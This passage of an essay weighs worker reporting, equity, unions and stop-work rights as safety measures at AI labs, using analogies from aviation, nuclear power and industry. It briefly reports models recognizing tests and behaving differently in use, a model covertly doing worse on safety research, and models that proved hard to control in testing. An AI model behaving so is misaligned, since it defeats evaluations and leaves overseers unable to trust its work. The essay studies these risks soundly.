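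The actual score for 2025 was 131 percent, and Boeing reports that it cut rework by 60 percent across its aircraft programs. The bonus formula is unlikely to explain much of this improvement, because Boeing had also expanded training, was working under close supervision from the Federal Aviation Administration, and had just reduced the weight of safety in most bonuses.

### Shares and dissent at OpenAI and DeepMind

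When OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in November 2023, many of them were close to a large payout. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he came back.

The staff may have signed the letter to protect their money, but they had other reasons too, so nobody can tell from the letter how much the money mattered. The board had given them almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, so they had little reason to think that safety was at stake. Many admired Altman, and many feared that the company would collapse without him. Others may have signed because their colleagues did. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees had phoned people late at night to urge them to sign. Even Ilya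 Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter.

OpenAI's exit agreements used employees' equity more directly to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticize it or risk losing vested equity, which they had already earned by staying long enough. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

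Altman apologized and said that he had not known about the threat to cancel equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

Shares can discourage criticism far more when the company can take them away than when they only fall in value. The engineer in the model would lose $1,500 by following a procedure. If she had owned the same 0.01 percent of OpenAI at the Thrive price, she would have risked her whole $8.6 million stake by criticizing the company after she left.

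Until OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its staff held units that entitled them to part of its future profits. These units became ordinary shares in the restructuring, after which employees and investors other than Microsoft together held 47 percent of the company. That month, current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of their holdings at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion.

Equity may also have helped end an earlier dispute at Google DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an independent ethics board, which met only once, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. They may have had other reasons to stay, such as needing Google's computers, but Google evidently thought money would help.

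### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares that staff and others could still acquire, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, and the company had 5,300 employees by September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That would average about $18.5 million per employee, but early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, and some of the options may belong to people who have left.

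Options can encourage gambling, because the holder gains if the share price rises and loses only the option if the price collapses. Anthropic's options do this less than most, because their holders can buy shares for an average of $2.89. That is so far below the current price that the options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do.

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 0.01 percent of Anthropic is worth $150 million. If skipping a test saved the company $15 million, the holder of that stake would gain $1,500, and an engineer with a $15 million stake would gain $150. Sums that small are unlikely to persuade people that rich to skip a test, so shares probably have little effect on whether engineers carry out routine steps properly. Shares matter more when staff consider challenging a decision that could change the value of the whole company. A long pause in training that cut Anthropic's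 value by a tenth would cost the holder of the $150 million stake about $15 million.

Some employees object despite holding shares. In September, while Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to list their shares, staff urged executives to pause development until there were better safeguards, The Irish Times reported. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic that month. But news reports would not have covered employees who kept quiet because of their shares.

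A lab also faces financial pressures beyond its share price. By the time of the listing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal. Although Anthropic is far richer than a struggling plywood mill, its staff might likewise worry that a long delay would endanger the company and their jobs.

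How soon staff can sell their shares affects whether they take the longer view that supporters of ownership hope for. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there at least two years sell up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person. A further sale in April 2026 paid shareholders, including current and former staff, about $4.66 billion. Employees could sell another 10 percent on the day of the listing and can sell 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results.

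After that, most employees must arrange their sales in advance, fixing the number of shares, price and date, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. So an engineer who learns of a serious accident on Monday can't decide to sell on Tuesday, before the public finds out. She has to share in the loss, which gives her some reason to prevent accidents. But if a sale she arranged months ago is due on Friday, she also has a reason to hope nobody reports the accident before then.

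Anthropic also gives employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and have no financial value (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. Someone who has pledged most of her shares has less to gain personally from a risky release, although she may still want her charity to receive as much as possible. According to thezvi, employees and founders voting together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the employees' votes could help defeat the one body at Anthropic whose members have no financial stake in the company.

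### Pay for safety at AI labs

No frontier lab is known to tie engineers' pay to how well they follow safety procedures. Executives' pay at Anthropic does not appear to depend on safety either. Dario Amodei's package of nearly $18 million for 2025 consisted mainly of salary, options, shares that vest over time, security costs and the proceeds of a share buyback, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

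In 2024, Microsoft, which also trains AI models, made part of its senior executives' pay depend on progress in cybersecurity, after hackers had broken into its systems and read American officials' emails. It also began to assess every employee's contribution to security in performance reviews. These rules cover the security of Microsoft's products and systems in general, but a lab could use similar reviews to reward engineers who follow its containment rules or report their own mistakes. But the manager who writes an engineer's review may also want a model released quickly, and so may be reluctant to reward caution that delays it.

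## Which findings carry over to AI labs and which do not

Nobody has published a test of any of these arrangements at a frontier lab, so the case for them is an argument by analogy. The argument is that an arrangement made another industry safer through a certain mechanism, and that the same mechanism works at AI labs, so the arrangement will make them safer too.

Certain accidents fell sharply at one of the railway sites that tried close-call reporting, probably because workers who no longer feared punishment admitted mistakes nobody had seen, and the railway could then remove the causes. AI engineers also make mistakes that nobody else sees, and they worry about their jobs. If fear keeps them quiet, a lab that protected engineers who reported mistakes would learn sooner about problems such as open network routes.

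Some of these arrangements brought no improvement that could carry over to labs. Employee-owned plywood mills were no safer than their competitors, and Finnish workers were as likely to take long sick leave after they gained a seat among their managers as before. Whether the other findings carry over depends on how each arrangement worked, and labs differ from mines, airlines and garment factories in several ways that could stop it from working there.

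### Who gets hurt, and how soon it shows

Union miners and the garment workers on Bangladesh's safety committees were protecting themselves, whereas engineers at an AI lab mostly protect strangers. A committee of engineers might therefore focus first on problems that hurt engineers, such as being woken by alarms.

Reporting in aviation depends less on workers' concern for their own physical safety. Pilots are on board the aircraft, but the mechanics and dispatchers who report under the same kind of program stay on the ground. They still have a reason to report, because reporting protects them from punishment they could face if they stayed silent. The same protection would give an AI engineer an equally good reason to report, no matter whom her mistake might harm.

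Pilots also find out about their errors quickly. A pilot who descends to the wrong altitude usually hears from a controller within minutes, so she knows she has an error to report. A fault in an AI model can stay hidden much longer. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned in 2026, has described how a model might recognize a test, behave well during it and act quite differently in use. The engineers who ran that test would not know there was a fault to report.

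Delay of this kind also happens outside AI, as with the defective tires from Decatur, which took years to fail. But it limits what protected reporting can achieve at a lab. Reporting should work for simple mistakes, such as a network route left open over a weekend, because people can find them in the log by Monday. It will catch deeper faults only if people also report things that just look odd, as the agents' message board did in May.

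### Procedures that may be wrong

The assembly workers at NUMMI could write good standards because anyone could see whether a part fitted. At an AI lab, the right procedure is sometimes unknown. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have found no reliable technical way to control their strongest unreleased models during internal testing. The Indian Express reported Robinson's warning that AI's abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment, or how to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals.

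Following a bad test exactly produces false confidence. Suppose ten engineers run an alignment test as written and the model passes. An eleventh reads the model's reasoning and finds a remark that the questions look like a test. Her report is more useful than the ten passing results, and so is an objection that the test should not count until someone has investigated the remark. Reporting and challenge therefore matter more at a lab than in an industry with well-proven procedures, and compliance matters less.

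Uncertainty also strengthens the argument for giving engineers a say in the rules. An aircraft maker's head office has decades of accident records that a machinist has never seen. But a lab's safety team has only a few years of experience, with models that have already been replaced, so the engineers running the tests may know as much as the team does. However, these engineers may also agree on a bad test, as the pajama pressers agreed on a low output.

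Other lab procedures, such as keeping passwords away from a model and testing the final version rather than an earlier one, are well understood. They are ordinary good practice, much like the coding rules that developers at GCC came to accept. Findings on compliance in other workplaces should apply better to containment than to tests of a model's intentions.

### Regulators, secrets and rivals

An FAA inspector helps decide what happens to a pilot's report, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep Millstone's reactors shut until the company treated its engineers better. No American official has a comparable role inside an AI lab. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the president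 they would do so, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported.

In one respect, protected reporting depends less on a regulator at an AI lab than at an airline. A pilot wants the FAA's forgiveness because the FAA can suspend her licence. An AI engineer has no such licence, so her employer can promise most of the protection she needs without a regulator. But if the employer breaks that promise, she has no equivalent of the FAA inspector to turn to, and staff who have seen colleagues fired may not trust the lab's promise.

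Secrecy makes it harder to bring in outsiders. A railway worker can tell NASA about a missed stop signal without giving away anything valuable, but an AI engineer's report might reveal how the lab trains its next model. When METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

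The second reason is safety, so even a lab with no interest in profit would keep some secrets. An engineer can still tell a colleague about a mistake, but secrecy hinders outside bodies that collect reports, union officials who work elsewhere, and people at other labs who might have learned from a near miss.

Competition between labs is the most serious obstacle to staff challenging unsafe work. Workers who stop a dangerous job on an oil platform are safer whatever other oil companies do, but engineers who delay a dangerous model make the public safer only if no rival releases a similar one the following month. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in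 which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by refusing.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models hours after the Defense Department cut back its use of Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

A leading lab has some room to slow down alone. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 more were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so the company will lose less than six weeks of progress. Rivalry matters even less for precautions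 that take little effort, since an engineer's admission that she left a route open won't make a lab fall behind.

### Scarce staff who disagree

AI researchers have an advantage over miners and factory workers because they are hard to replace. Firestone could hire substitutes for its strikers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary from early 2025, cites a technologist's guess that about 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had been growing. In 2025, competition pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). A researcher with such offers can argue with her boss more safely than a contractor on an oil rig can.

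Scarcity therefore makes challenge easier than the evidence from other industries suggests. It does not improve compliance and may reduce it, because a manager will hesitate to discipline a star employee who skips a test.

Scarce workers also don't always use their power. Reis (2025) noted in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that AI workers had a history of resisting their employers but seemed to be doing so less in recent years. The petitions and resignations of 2026 suggest this has changed, though only some staff took part.

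Staff at AI labs disagree about how dangerous their work is, whereas coal miners all accept that a falling roof can kill. This disagreement could be a problem for joint governance, because Ontario's safety committees reduced accidents only where managers and workers both had some sympathy for the idea. Shortly after Anthropic's listing, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions in reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

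*AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, in International Business Times UK, reports that sources described tests in which controlling a model had been difficult or even impossible. Two dozen sources are enough to establish a serious dispute, but they can't show how many employees are on each side, and employees who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most.

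Petitions give a rough idea of the numbers. A July 28 copy of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by September, so roughly one in ten had signed. The share at Google was tiny, but most of its staff don't work on frontier models. The total number of signatures had risen to 1,324 by early August, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

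The list includes recruiters and salespeople, so it does not show what share of engineers signed. Nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous, even though the petition criticized no company and several senior executives signed it by name. Some may value their privacy, but others may have been afraid to take even such a mild position in public.

Far fewer employees have endorsed a stronger demand. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely. A month later only six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Opinion has probably changed since the Hugging Face break-in, which happened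 after those 15 people signed. They also signed without their executives, unlike many of the later signatories.

A substantial minority of Anthropic's staff is probably worried enough to sign something, but fewer would probably vote to stop training. The 2023 revolt of OpenAI's staff suggests that giving power to the majority of staff might not make a lab more cautious. Protected reporting and a right to halt a run avoid this problem because one worried engineer can use them without majority support.

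### When AI does the research

All these comparisons assume that people do the work, which is becoming less true at AI labs. In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reported. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered that number very uncertain.

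The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people still direct this research and use AI mainly as an assistant, but that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

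As AI takes over more tasks, people carry out fewer steps of a safety procedure themselves. An engineer who once set up a test herself may ask an AI agent to set up ten and then read a summary. She has fewer chances to make a mistake, but also fewer chances to notice a strange line in a log. Protecting employees who report problems doesn't help if nobody has seen the problem. Compliance also comes to depend on the agent, which has no job to lose or shares to gain. OpenAI has already found one of its models covertly doing worse work on safety research.

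Automation also threatens staff's bargaining power. Lovely argues that once AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive researchers with computer chips, so these researchers will lose their leverage before the rest of the population does. He urges them to use it now. He thinks they can influence whether their employers sign a military contract, but does not expect them, even at their strongest, to turn the companies away from automating human work.

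Some researchers share his view of the timing. They believe their expertise will command a premium for only a limited time, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). But a person who expects to be replaceable soon may try to earn as much as possible before then, instead of using her remaining influence to promote safety.

Lovely wrote in May 2026 that full automation would probably not arrive by the end of that year. METR's assessment still suggests that little time remains before then. METR found no clear evidence that anything would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi calculated that, by simple extrapolation, AI that improves itself without human help would be less than a year away.

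Employees' leverage could rise before it falls. If an engineer with AI assistants does the work of several people, the lab loses several people's work when she walks out, provided the assistants can't carry on without her. In November McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The few dozen people who make those contributions may therefore have more power than ever, even as labs find it easier to manage without most of their colleagues. A threat by a small group of researchers would then have better prospects than a union that needs a majority of 1,200 staff. Neither group could rely on a concession to outlast its power unless a contract or a law secured it, as Google showed when it withdrew its promise on weapons.

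### The case for hierarchy and inspection

Many people would say that nuclear plants and airports are better models for a dangerous technology than a pajama factory, and that they are not run by vote. Robinson used these industries as examples in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped write its Preparedness Framework. He argued that labs need several layers of safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error can't lead to disaster. In a WBOI interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an airport mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards catch. He said that government could make such protection an expectation for AI.

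The case for hierarchy and regulation is strong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator and can take the licence away. One supervisor is in charge of each shift, and the Commission keeps its own inspectors at every working plant. Under a similar system at OpenAI, a particular person would have had to decide on June 27 whether to stop the agents' run, and a reckless decision could have ended that person's career. The system wouldn't depend on staff agreeing about the danger or caring about strangers. No lab would lose ground by obeying rules that also bound its rivals. The inspectors would represent the public, who have no seat on a committee of managers and engineers. The inspectors would also remain after AI had replaced the researchers.

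Amodei now favours something similar. In his essay of November 30 he asked for a federal law that would make companies assess risks before every training run and every release, according to UA.News. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. The law would also require embedded assessors.

But nuclear plants and airlines also depend on what their workers report, and sometimes on their willingness to defy a superior. An American reactor operator can shut the reactor down without a manager's approval if they think it is unsafe. Workers at a typical plant file thousands of reports of faults a year. When they stop speaking up, licences and inspectors may not be enough to keep a plant safe, as Millstone showed. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, staff noticed filters clogging with rust from 1999 onwards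 but did not find out why. In 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the plant.

Airlines learned a similar lesson from aviation's deadliest accident. In 1977, a KLM captain on Tenerife began to take off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether another airliner was still on the runway, but the captain dismissed the question, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines have since trained junior crew members to challenge their captains and captains to listen. The FAA also requires American airlines to give employees a confidential way to report hazards.

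These industries need workers to report problems and challenge decisions, but not to elect directors or own shares. Their example therefore counts against board seats and profit-sharing as safety measures. It supports protected reporting and a clear right to stop work, which regulators and hierarchical organisations have themselves adopted.

Copying the nuclear industry would also be hard, because an examiner can license an operator only if somebody knows the right answers. The rules for reactors and aircraft grew out of decades of accidents, and a new AI regulator would at first know less than the engineers it inspected. Robinson calls for a change of culture as well as regulation. "We need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws," he wrote in a passage that People Matters quotes.

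A senior member of OpenAI's safety staff had tried to work from the inside. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a new way of thinking at the company, but found this next to impossible because it moved so fast. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It did both that autumn, so it did respond to warnings, but he still concluded that he could do more by leaving.

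### The arrangements compared

In the table below, "well supported" means that there is good evidence for the mechanism from another industry and that it should also work at an AI lab. "Plausible" means that the mechanism could work at a lab but the evidence is thin or indirect. "Doubtful" means that the evidence is unfavourable or that the mechanism depends on something labs lack.

| Arrangement | Compliance | Reporting | Challenge |
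|---|---|---|---|
| A say in writing procedures | Plausible: engineers know which steps fail, but the experiments measured output, not rule-following | Plausible: people have more reason to point out faults if someone fixes them | Doubtful: people may be slow to object to a rule they helped to write |
| Protected reporting | Plausible: reports show which steps go wrong, so the lab can fix them | Well supported: airlines and railways got workers to report by removing the threat of punishment, which engineers also fear | Doubtful: it covers honest errors, not objections to a manager's plan |
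| Joint safety committee | Plausible: committees in Bangladesh got workers to use more protective equipment, but it protected the workers themselves | Plausible: recorded minor injuries rose, if anything, in the same factories | Doubtful: those committees did not speed up costly repairs, and delaying a release is costly |
| Stop-work authority | Doubtful: it has little bearing on routine steps | Doubtful: it helps only once someone has recognized a danger | Plausible: it settles who may halt a run, but people seldom use it |
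| Union or other collective action | Doubtful: miners had their own lives to protect, while engineers mostly protect strangers | Plausible: union miners reported more minor injuries, and a just-cause rule would protect engineers too | Plausible: scarce researchers can threaten to stop work, but automation may weaken the threat |
| Employee directors | Doubtful: a director is remote from daily testing | Doubtful: workers held half the seats at Volkswagen, and the cheating stayed hidden | Plausible: a director can tell the board what executives leave out, but the others can outvote her |
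| Profit-sharing and shares | Doubtful: a hasty release can pay off for owners while outsiders bear the risk | Doubtful: news of an incident can lower the share price | Doubtful: a larger stake makes a long delay more expensive for its owner |
| Bonus for specific safety work | Plausible: it rewards care if someone checks the work | Plausible: a lab can reward useful reports, but a bonus for few incidents would discourage them | Doubtful: the manager who awards it may want a quick release |
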